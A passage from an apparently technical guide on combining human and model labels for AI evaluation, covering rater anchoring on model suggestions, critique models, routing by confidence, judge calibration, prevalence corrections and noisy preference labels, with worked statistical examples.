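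## Having people and models label together

People and model judges find different items hard, so a developer might hope to catch more mistakes by using both. The table shows four ways to do this when a doctor and a model judge compare two replies about the feverish child.

| Arrangement | What the doctor does | How independent the labels are |
|---|---|---|
| The model suggests a label and a person approves it | Sees "Reply B is safer" already ticked, then confirms or changes it | The doctor's label depends on the model's, so a match isn't a second opinion |
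| The model writes a critique and a person decides | Reads a note that reply A recommends aspirin, then chooses | The doctor makes the choice, but the note draws attention to some flaws and away from others |
| The developer divides the items | Labels only the pairs that the model is unsure about | Neither affects the other's labels, but each pair has only one source and nobody checks it |
| Both label separately and a rule combines the results | Chooses without seeing the model's answer | Independent, apart from mistakes that both make for the same reason |

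People and a model labeling together need to do better than the better of the two working alone, or the developer could save money by dropping the other. Many combinations fail this test. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

### Approving the model's suggestions

People who see a plausible answer first tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much this changes labels. They had five crowd workers tag each of 200 excerpts from community discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, choosing any of 20 topics that applied. A control group worked without help. Other groups saw GPT-4's suggested tags as a plain list, as a list identified as AI-generated, or already highlighted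 on the form. The researchers repeated the plain-list version with tags from Llama 3.1 70B, and again with discussions from Boston, which had their own control group. In all, 410 people produced more than 7,000 annotations.

The suggestions didn't make raters faster. On the New York excerpts, the control group averaged 54 seconds per excerpt and the assisted groups averaged 66 to 91. The assisted groups also had to say how helpful the suggestions were, which could have hidden a small time saving. Raters who saw suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they did no better on simple questions that tested their understanding.

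The raters' labels moved much closer to GPT-4's when they had its help. Without help, a majority of raters assigned 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had suggested. With help, a majority assigned 81% to 87% of them, whether or not the form disclosed that the suggestions came from AI. All five raters assigned 8% of the suggested tags without help and 38% when the tags were already highlighted. The number of excerpts tagged with one topic, basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19, which could change a health department's view of what persuades people.

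Schroeder and colleagues then graded the models against the labels using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when a model assigns most of the tags in the reference labels and few others. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided raters' labels and 0.79 against the labels from raters who had seen its suggestions. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The largest increase was GPT-4's on a tag about health education, from 0.20 to 0.76.

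We can't tell from the experiment whether the suggestions misled raters or reminded them of topics they had overlooked, because the unaided raters' labels were the only reference and those raters often disagreed. Either way, the higher F1 isn't evidence that the models were good at tagging.

### How a score can rise when the model hasn't changed

Suppose model A flags 30 of 100 replies as harmful. Raters working alone also flag 30, and 15 of these are the same replies. F1 is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags on both sides:

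$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 15}{30 + 30} = 0.50$$

Now the developer shows the raters model A's flags. The raters add ten of its flags and drop ten of their own, so they still flag 30 replies. Model A's 30 flags haven't changed, but 25 of them now match the raters' flags, so its F1 is 0.83.

These labels can also put models in the wrong order. Suppose model B also flags 30 replies, and 24 of them match the unaided raters' flags. If raters dropped eight of those 24 flags after seeing model A's answers, and none of the flags they added match model B's other six, model B is left with 16 matches.

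| | Raters worked alone | Raters saw model A's flags |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for model A | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| F1 for model B | 0.80 | 0.53 |

If the unaided raters were right, a developer who relied on the second column would choose the worse model.

Schroeder and colleagues studied crowd workers with no special knowledge of the subject, using models that are now old and a task with several defensible answers. Experts applying a precise safety policy might overrule a model more readily, and a stronger model would make more suggestions worth accepting. But labels based on that model's suggestions would still be a poor test of it, because they would partly be its own answers.

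### The case for assistance

Raters also miss many errors when they work without help, as the crowd workers did when they checked assertive replies for factual errors. A doctor might read past a wrong dose in a long reply but could check it in a minute once someone pointed it out. Critiques are meant to help in this way, by giving the rater a specific claim to check rather than a verdict to accept.

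In an early test at OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to find faults in code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors produced training examples with known answers by inserting subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describing each one. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

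When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results were more comprehensive than critiques the contractors wrote alone, and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. The edited critiques contained fewer invented bugs and quibbles than CriticGPT's, but more than those the contractors wrote alone.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that one rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the reply alongside the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Second raters working without critiques lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" replies. The gap is partly because the 24% covers only replies CriticGPT had criticised. Some raters may also have been persuaded by a false critique. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on the new labels, and they warn that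 critic models could introduce consistent biases.

### Trials on facts and safety

More recent trials have tested what a rater should see. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, warns that raters might always defer to an AI that gives them the answer with a persuasive explanation. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem at the same company in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They asked crowd workers whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate, and gave most of them help from an AI fact-checker that searched the web. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence, of which it judged only 60.5% correctly.

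Nine groups of raters saw different parts of the fact-checker's work, and a tenth group saw none of it. Showing raters search results and quoted evidence, without any reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that made them significantly more accurate overall. On sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly, this evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. On sentences it had misjudged, raters scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict scored 84% to 86% when it was right, but they did significantly worse than raters without help when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy did not measurably improve.

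Evidence no longer helped when Jain and colleagues went back to the same pool of raters. Practice had raised the raters' unaided accuracy across all the sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%, and showing them the fact-checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A developer who tests an assistant with new raters should therefore test it again once they have experience.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker effect on questions that ranged from science to detecting deception. On items where GPT-5-mini was least confident, raters were right 28.4% of the time alone and 38.3% when they saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations. The model alone scored 37.7%. There were only 122 of these test items, so the assisted raters' lead over the model was less than one item. Raters improved by 17.4 percentage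 points where the model's suggestion was correct but not significantly where it was wrong, so they were mostly accepting good suggestions rather than catching bad ones.

The researchers also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and asking people only the parts that the model was unsure about. This helped with reading long documents but not with detecting deception. They suspect that the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was behaving deceptively.

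The largest of these trials on safety tasks is also the most discouraging. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, which included lies told by AI models, unsafe plans for AI agents and factual questions. Three people's votes decided each item. One kind of AI help gave people up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, in random order, with a short reason for each. The other split the item into smaller questions and filled in Gemini's answers where Gemini was confident.

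| Help | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Accuracy on all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet | Up 7.3 points | Down from 36.7% to 20.6% | Down from 62.5% to 61.7% |
| Smaller questions, part-answered by Gemini | Up 11.5 points | Down from 36.2% to 21.8% | Up from 62.5% to 64.5% |

With the model's help, people corrected far fewer of its mistakes, although the last column suggests the help did almost no harm. On detailed unsafe plans, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's. Raters with Sonnet's help were also less accurate overall than Sonnet alone, which scored 65.3%. Raters with Gemini's help did slightly better than Gemini alone, whose accuracy works out at about 63.4%, but that difference could be due to chance.

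Shi and colleagues ran the assisted and unassisted versions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random, so some of the differences may come from who took part. Still, on items the models got wrong, raters' accuracy fell by a similar amount with two kinds of help from two different models. A developer should report raters' accuracy separately for items the model got right and items it got wrong. Raters are there to correct the model's mistakes, and an average over all items can hide a drop in how often they do so.

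### Dividing the items

Instead of helping raters, a developer can route each item to whichever source is more likely to label it correctly. Suppose the model labels everything except the items sent to people. The accuracy of the whole system is then:

$$P(\text{model right}) + P(\text{sent, only people right}) - P(\text{sent, only model right})$$

In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items. Unaided people were right and Sonnet wrong on another 12.7%, while the reverse was true of 15.5%. Sending people only that 12.7% and leaving the rest to Sonnet would give 78.0% accuracy, the most that routing could achieve. Sending people everything would give 62.5%, and sending them a random half would give 63.9%. Routing therefore improves on the model only if the developer can guess which items the model gets wrong and people get right.

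The model's confidence is the usual guide to which items people should label, and it worked for fact-checking. Jain and colleagues had their AI judge each sentence 50 times and measured its confidence by how often it gave its most common verdict. Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right on 87.7%, and the majority verdict of unaided raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 low-confidence sentences, the raters were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Sending those sentences to the raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving the raters evidence raised it to 91.3%.

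These gains are probably slightly overstated. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off from those that worked best on the same sentences they used to measure the gains. They also let people who had taken part before join the evidence-assisted group, so some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may come from practice. In the later round, when raters were more experienced, routing sentences to raters who had no assistance reached 90.3%.

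Routing has done worse on a wider range of tasks. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points over their model alone, partly because people were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of items. Shi and colleagues tried 260 set-ups. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each set-up after seeing the test results, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. Confidence was too weak a guide for routing. Sonnet's confidence was higher for a random right answer than for a random wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

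Routing by confidence also means that nobody sees the model's confident mistakes. If the model assigns high confidence to the false claim that aspirin is safe for feverish children, the doctor won't see any pair that depends on it. The developer should send the doctor a random sample of confident labels as well as the doubtful ones.

### Combining separate labels

If people and models label every item without seeing each other's answers, the developer can compare their labels and decide later how much weight to give each source. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, tried this on 3,177 pieces of text from 200 research abstracts. GPT-4 and 415 MTurk workers labelled each piece as background, purpose, method, finding or other. The workers used one of two forms, and 20 workers labelled each piece on each form.

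GPT-4 matched a biomedical expert's labels 83.6% of the time. The workers' best result was 81.5%, after the researchers removed everyone they had caught doing poor work and weighted the rest with a simple version of Dawid–Skene. Adding GPT-4 as one more worker raised the best result to 87.5%. The workers were better than GPT-4 at recognising findings but worse at everything else.

However, only two of the 16 combinations of form and voting method beat GPT-4 alone. A plain majority of all the workers was right less than half the time, so if GPT-4 had been given one equal vote among 20, the workers would usually have outvoted it. The developer needs a method that can identify the more accurate source, and a set of reference labels to check that it has. He and colleagues relied on one expert for those labels, and their second expert agreed with her 85.9% of the time, so differences of a few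 points depend partly on her judgment. The extra accuracy was also expensive, as twenty workers cost about $8.50 per abstract, while ten runs of GPT-4 cost $0.61.

The 2024 models are out of date, but people may still add something that a second model doesn't. In Shi and colleagues' trial, errors had a correlation of 0.41 between a person and a model, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. The advantage of this lower correlation disappears if the raters secretly consult a chatbot.

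### Safeguards

The safest way to use suggestions is to have raters record their own label first. A doctor chooses between two replies, then sees the model's choice or critique and can change the label. The developer keeps both labels but uses only the first to score the model. If the doctor changes 20 labels, and another doctor who doesn't know which label came first prefers the new one in 15 cases, the model's help is probably worth having. Shi and colleagues suggest asking for a judgment before showing advice, but they didn't test it. Labeling this way also takes longer, and raters who expect to see the model's answer may put less effort into their first label.

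A cheaper check is to withhold the model's suggestions on a random sample of items. Suppose raters label 500 of a project's 10,000 items this way. If they agree with the model on 78% of those and on 92% of the rest, the suggestions are changing about one label in seven. The margin of error on the 78% is under 4 points. Any published score for the model should come from the 500 items. The sample has to be random because raters agree with the model more often on easy items, with or without suggestions. The same raters should label both sets.

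Finally, the developer should store the exact suggestion or critique each rater saw, when it appeared, the model version, and any edits the rater made. Shi and colleagues ran into problems when their software treated early labels with no record of assistance as unassisted. On one set of factual questions, this gave the unassisted group about 7.3 votes per question and the assisted groups about 3.2. The extra votes made the unassisted group more accurate, which reversed the apparent effect of the help. On another set, the software discarded 25.8% of unassisted answers because of how people had typed them, but only 0.08% of answers from raters working on Gemini's smaller questions, whose form restricted what they could type. The researchers were able to fix both problems before publishing because they could still trace which labels came from which form.

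## Checking model labels against people and correcting them

A model judge can label 10,000 replies overnight, but the developer can't tell how many of those labels people would dispute until people have labelled some of the same replies. The replies with both kinds of label are the calibration set. The developer can use this set to decide whether the judge is good enough for the task and to correct the rates calculated from its labels.

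### Drawing the calibration set

The calibration set should be a random sample of the replies that the judge will label. If the developer picks clear examples by hand, the judge will look more accurate than it is. The replies should also be new to whoever wrote the judge's prompt, because a prompt that someone revised until it worked on 100 replies will naturally do well on those 100. Two or three people should label each reply without seeing the judge's answer, and the developer should keep each person's label. If the developer plans to compare several models, they need a random sample from each, since the judge may make more mistakes on one model's replies than on another's.

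### Reading a validation table

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 26 chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users or inventing a personal life. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether each reply broke a given rule. To check its judgments, six people labeled 90 replies, with two people labeling each reply.

| Who is compared | Comparisons | Agreement | Kappa |
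|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and all six people | 180 | 86.7% | 0.71 |
| The two people who labelled the same reply | 90 | 88.9% | 0.76 |
| Judge and the person it matched least | 30 | 76.7% | 0.43 |
| Judge and the person it matched most | 30 | 93.3% | 0.86 |

The researchers conclude that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. But the 180 comparisons involve only 90 verdicts, so the 86.7% has a margin of error of about 7 points.

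We can also work out how often the judge disagreed with both people. The two people agreed with each other on 80 of the 90 replies. On the other 10, the judge necessarily agreed with one person and disagreed with the other. Of the 80, the judge agreed with both people on 73 and disagreed with both on 7.

A pooled figure can hide a rule that the judge applies badly, so Huang and colleagues had people label another 180 replies, 20 for each of nine rules. The judge agreed with people 97.5% of the time on whether a chatbot had invented personal details, but only 70% of the time on flattery, where the two people agreed with each other on 90% of replies. These rates imply that the judge contradicted both people on 5 of the 18 flattery replies they agreed on. Twenty replies are too few to measure the judge's error rate, but these disagreements are a good reason to distrust the benchmark's results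 on flattery, which was one of the most common violations it found. The models' overall ranking barely changed when judges from OpenAI and Google replaced Claude, but this is little reassurance about flattery, because both of those judges agreed with people even less on that rule, at 65%.

### Individual raters or their consensus?

Developers often measure how often a judge agrees with the majority vote of several raters, then compare that figure with how often two raters agree with each other. This favours the judge, because a majority vote contains fewer random errors than one person's labels. Suppose three raters are each right 85% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and a judge is right 82% of the time. The majority is right 94% of the time, so the judge agrees with it on 78% of items, while two raters agree with each other on only 75%. The judge therefore looks better than a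 rater, although it is less accurate than all three. Comparing the judge with one rater at a time gives 72% agreement, which correctly places it slightly below the raters.

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) reports both comparisons. It tested whether chatbots refuse to help with scientific misconduct, and three people checked 1,000 of the AI judges' verdicts. The main judge, GPT-5.5, had a kappa of 0.857 with the people's consensus. Kappas between a judge and one person ranged from 0.804 to 0.922, and those between two people from 0.852 to 0.894, so this judge seems to perform about as well as a person. It also had an easier job than a judge of flattery, because refusals are easier to recognise.

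A judge can be bad even when its kappa with an expert is close to the kappa between experts. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the judge had to decide whether a model kept, softened, dropped or replaced its claim after a user challenged it. The judge's kappa with an expert was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between two experts. But when both experts chose the same answer, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. This rose to 85.2% when the researchers merged the four answers into two, so the judge could tell whether a model had stood by its claim but not whether it had softened it.

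### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test that compares a model with individual human raters to decide whether it can replace them. The test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items.

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, calculate how closely the judge matches the remaining raters, and how closely the rater who was left out matches them.
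2. Count the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as that rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus a margin, $\varepsilon$. The margin gives the judge credit for being cheaper. The researchers use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
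4. Repeat this for every rater, and adjust the results for the number of tests so that a lucky win doesn't count.
5. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Suppose that, over 100 items, the judge matches the other raters better than one rater does on 12 items, worse on 15, and equally well on 73. The judge then does at least as well as the rater on 85% of items, and the rater does at least as well as the judge on 88%. The judge doesn't win with the margin for crowd workers ($p = 0.09$) but does with the margin for experts ($p < 0.001$). The margin is larger for experts because they cost more, but this makes the test most lenient on the tasks where a developer was willing to pay for expertise. A developer who cares more about accuracy than cost should choose a smaller margin.

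In the original experiments, at least one of six models passed on nine of ten datasets. None passed on MT-Bench, the only dataset in which people compared conversations with two chatbots. Those models are now old. MT-Bench also had only about two labels per item, so leaving out one rater left about one label for comparison.

The basic test isn't suited to rare behaviour. If 2 of 100 replies are harmful and every rater labels all 100 correctly, a judge that calls everything safe still agrees with the raters on 98. The raters agree with each other on all 100, but the 2-point difference is well inside the test's margin, so the judge passes despite missing both harmful replies. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for unbalanced labels.

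The test also requires the same few people to label many items, which is rare in preference datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha falls. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If alpha is 0.40 among people, disagreement is 0.60 and may rise to 0.66, so alpha must stay above 0.34, with enough data to show that the result isn't due to chance.

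The researchers tested 18 models, including recent ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 20 datasets. Judges passed in 35.3% of the 201 combinations of judge and dataset. This rose to 47.3% when the researchers counted each judge's best prompt, which gave it several chances to pass. Every judge passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on persuasion or loneliness. The test worked well on one image dataset with known answers, where eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

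A pass means little if the human raters hardly agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass when the raters' alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A judge that follows the larger of two groups with opposing views will also usually pass, so a developer who needs to represent both should test the judge against each group separately.

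### When a rare behaviour looks common

Even a judge that passes such a test can give a badly wrong estimate of how often something happens. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's replies are harmful. The judge flags 80% of the harmful replies (its sensitivity) and correctly labels 95% of the safe ones as safe (its specificity). The table shows the results for 10,000 replies.

| | Harmful | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
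| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The judge's flags give a rate of 6.5%, more than three times the true rate. About three-quarters of those flags are wrong, a similar share to the AI-use detector's when only 2% of raters used AI.

If the developer knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards to the true rate $\theta$. The reported rate $p$ is the sum of the correct flags and the false alarms:

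$$p = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Collecting the terms that contain $\theta$ gives $p = \theta(\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1) + 1 - \text{specificity}$, and so:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.065 + 0.95 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} = 0.02$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model judges. They show that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The judge in this example would report the right figure only if the true rate were 20%.

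A validation table should give sensitivity and specificity as well as agreement, because the correction depends on both. In EUDAIMONIA, xAI's Grok-4.7 had the lowest measured violation rate, at 13.8%. The true rate would be about 5% if the judge had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, but about 15% if it had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. Either judge would agree with people about 90% of the time on a sample in which 40% of replies broke the rules.

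### Subtracting the judge's average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a more general method that makes no assumptions about how the judge goes wrong. The developer takes the judge's rate on the unchecked replies and subtracts the judge's average error on the calibration set:

$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

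Here $m$ is the number of replies in the calibration set, $\hat Y_j$ is the judge's label for reply $j$ (1 for harmful, 0 for safe) and $Y_j$ is the human label. Suppose the judge flags 65 replies in a random calibration set of 1,000, and people flag 20. The judge's average error is (65 − 20)/1,000, or 4.5 percentage points, and subtracting that from 6.5% gives 2%. The same formula works for scores out of ten.

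A refined version, called PPI++, gives the judge's labels a weight, $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the formula above, and setting $\lambda = 0$ uses only the human labels. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the judge is biased. With a suitable weight, it is also at least as precise as an estimate from the human labels alone.

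Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that subtracting the average error gives a more precise estimate than the sensitivity and specificity correction in large samples, provided that the calibration set is a random subset of the data. Applying their formulas to 1,000 replies with both kinds of label and another 10,000 with only the judge's gives these 95% margins of error, in percentage points:

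| Method | True rate 2%, sensitivity 80%, specificity 95% | True rate 50%, sensitivity and specificity 90% |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 human labels alone | ±0.9 | ±3.1 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | ±2.0 | ±2.6 |
| Subtracting the average error | ±1.5 | ±2.2 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±0.8 | ±2.0 |

In the second column, the judge's labels with the best weight are worth nearly 1,400 extra human labels. For the rare behaviour they are worth about 200, and either of the simpler corrections would give a less precise estimate than using the human labels alone, because the judge's false alarms add more noise than its correct flags remove.

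### How many human labels a rare behaviour needs

A random calibration set of 1,000 replies would contain only about 20 harmful ones. If the judge catches 16 of them, its sensitivity could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. However, the corrected rate depends much more on specificity. With a reported rate of 6.5%, the corrected rate would be 0.7% if the judge's specificity were 94% instead of 95%, and 3.3% if it were 96%. Searching for extra harmful replies would therefore help measure sensitivity but would hardly narrow the estimate of the overall rate.

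Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample, perhaps ten replies of each kind, and using it to decide how many more of each to collect. In one of their examples, which is unusually favourable, about 200 calibration labels give an interval less than 10 points wide. The judge in that example has a specificity of 70% and reports a rate of 30%. False alarms alone would explain that rate, so the corrected rate is zero and the interval can't extend below it. If the same judge reported 50%, their formula would require nearly 900 labels split evenly between the two kinds, or about 700 with the best split. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for planning the sample size when the developer intends to subtract the average error.

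For rare behaviour, the developer can get a more precise estimate from the same number of human labels by sampling flagged replies more heavily. Suppose people check half of the 650 flagged replies and a tenth of the 9,350 others, and find 80 harmful replies among the 325 flagged ones and 4 among the 935 others. Each flagged reply in the sample stands for two replies, and each of the others stands for ten, so the estimate is $80 \times 2 + 4 \times 10 = 200$ harmful replies, or 2%. The margin of error is roughly ±0.5 points, compared with ±0.8 if people had labelled 1,260 replies at random.

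If the developer leaves out the weights, the judge will seem to have caught 80 of 84 harmful replies, a sensitivity of 95% instead of 80%. The result also depends heavily on the few missed cases. If people had found eight missed cases instead of four, the estimated rate would be 2.4%.

Whichever method the developer uses, the published interval has to include uncertainty from both the calibration set and the test. With 10,000 test replies, the uncorrected rate of 6.5% has a margin of error of only ±0.5 points, so a reader would confidently rule out the true rate of 2%. The developer should publish the raw and corrected rates, the corrected interval, and the counts of right and wrong verdicts for each kind of reply.

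### When each correction misleads

Subtracting the average error fails if the calibration set has a different mix of replies from the test. Suppose the developer calibrates the same judge on hostile prompts, where 30% of replies are harmful. The judge labels 27.5% of them harmful, so it seems to understate the rate by 2.5 points. Adding 2.5 points to the 6.5% from ordinary conversations gives 9%, which is further from the true 2%. The sensitivity and specificity correction still gives 2%, and Lee and colleagues recommend it partly for this reason.

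But that works only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places. They may not be, because harmful replies to ordinary questions could be harder to spot. Sensitivity and specificity can also differ between models, and then the judge may rank the models in the wrong order.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of harmful replies | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
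| Judge's specificity | 95% | 98% |
| Rate the judge reports | 8.0% | 6.7% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Corrected with model A's error rates for both | 4.0% | 2.2% |

Model A is safer than model B, but the judge rates it worse, perhaps because model A discusses dangerous subjects responsibly and the judge reacts to the subject. Calibrating the judge on model A and reusing the result for model B would halve the labelling, but it widens the false gap from 1.3 points to 1.8.

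Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of reversal in real data. Model judges graded the answers that two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to exam questions with known answers. In biology, using one calibration set for both small models produced a confident result in favour of the less accurate one.

The problem is worst with poor judges, because the correction divides by $J$. $J$ is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When $J$ is low, a small mismatch in the error rates causes a large error in the result. With Mistral Large as the judge, $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen's biology answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, with an interval that included zero. In a simulation where $J$ was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was further from the truth than no correction.

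Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model, and how much it differs between models, before trusting a corrected comparison. This requires human labels for every model, so it loses much of the labeling effort that a shared calibration set would save. If $J$ is low, he advises treating every estimate with caution instead of looking for a better formula.

### Choosing a judge after seeing the results

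A developer can also get a wrong answer by trying several judges and prompts and keeping the result it likes, perhaps without realising it. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examines this problem in research that uses models to label text. In 96.3% of the cases studied, at least one combination of model and prompt led to a wrong conclusion, such as finding an effect that didn't exist, missing a real one or getting its direction wrong. Using only the best models reduced the share to 66.5%.

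These percentages measure how often at least one combination gave a wrong conclusion, not how often researchers reached one. In 98.9% of cases, at least one combination also gave the right conclusion. But a developer comparing two chatbots can likewise choose among judging set-ups. If the chatbots are equally good and each of 20 set-ups independently has a 5% chance of declaring a winner by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The chance is lower if the set-ups tend to make the same mistakes.

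The developer can prevent this by choosing the judge and prompt on the calibration set, before seeing which chatbot wins, and by publishing the results from every setup it tried. Correcting each result with human labels also helps, because properly corrected judges all estimate the same rate. If their corrected estimates are far apart, something is wrong with the calibration.

### When several labels are defensible

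The calculations so far assume that each reply has one right label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) considers items for which several ratings could be correct. It found that common validation methods picked a judge that performed 34% worse than the one picked by a method that allowed for more than one correct rating.

An invented example shows how the wrong judge can score highest. Of 100 replies, 60 clearly do or don't flatter the user, and either label is defensible for the other 40. Raters must choose one label for each reply, and the majority vote becomes the reference label.

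| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 60 clear replies | 54 | 60 |
| Matches the majority on the 40 open ones | 38 | 20 |
| Agreement with the majority | 92% | 80% |
| Gives a defensible label | 94% | 100% |

A developer who looks only at agreement with the majority will choose judge A, which makes six real mistakes, over judge B, which makes none. To find out which replies have more than one acceptable label, the developer can let raters mark every label they would accept. This changes what the judge has to match, so the developer should decide whether to do it before comparing judges. The developer shouldn't accept every label that any rater chose, because some are mistakes.

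### What a correction can't recover

Lee and colleagues state that they treat human evaluation as the truth and assume that raters have settled any disagreements. Their correction, like the others, therefore estimates what the raters would have said if they had labelled everything. Suppose 2% of replies are harmful and the raters catch them all, but also wrongly call 1% of the safe replies harmful. Their labels would give a rate of about 3%, and so would those of a perfectly corrected judge. If the raters are parents who don't know about aspirin, correcting the judge makes it reproduce their mistake.

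The estimate also applies only to replies like those in the calibration set. A judge calibrated on short English conversations may have different error rates on long or Portuguese ones. Its error rates can also change when the company that runs it updates the model, or when the developer trains the chatbot to avoid the judge's flags. After any such change, people need to label a new sample.

Finally, correcting the rate doesn't correct the individual labels. The developer in the earlier example knows that about 200 of the 10,000 replies are harmful, but the judge's list of 650 flagged replies still contains 490 safe ones and omits 40 harmful ones. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) uses human labels to adjust a judge's confidence in each verdict, accounting for features such as the order and length of the replies. On five sets of preference data, this reduced the judge's biases and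 made its choices more accurate. The method may be worth trying when a developer needs the labels themselves, as in training.

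## Training on imperfect labels

A developer trains on individual labels, including the wrong ones, and the damage depends on the pattern of the mistakes. Training mostly becomes less efficient if raters sometimes click the wrong reply by accident, but the model learns to flatter if they keep choosing flattering replies over better ones.

### Labels flipped at random

Suppose raters accidentally record the opposite of their choice in a share $e$ of cases, regardless of the replies. If a share $p$ of people prefer reply B, the share of labels that favour B is:

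$$p_{\text{observed}} = (1-e)p + e(1-p) = e + (1-2e)p$$

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same formula. If 70% of people prefer B and raters flip 25% of the labels, B gets 60% of the labels. B would still get most of the labels at any flip rate below 50%, because the formula gives exactly 50% when opinion is evenly divided and rises with $p$.

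But B's lead over an even split has shrunk from 20 points to 10. In general, the label errors multiply the lead by $1-2e$. The margin of error falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so the developer needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels to see a narrow preference equally clearly. A margin of error of 20 points takes about 24 labels, and one of 10 points takes about 96.

| Share of labels flipped | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
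|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

Flipped labels also shrink the gaps between reward scores. If flips reduce the measured preference for a response from 70% to 60%, its lead under Bradley–Terry falls from 0.85 points to 0.41. The reward model then understates how much better that response is, and the penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point has more influence than the developer intended.

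The calculation assumes the same flip rate for every pair. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that mistakes usually depend on the item, with complex or ambiguous prompts causing more disagreement. If so, the better reply in a pair wins only if fewer than half the raters get that pair wrong.

### Experiments with corrupted labels

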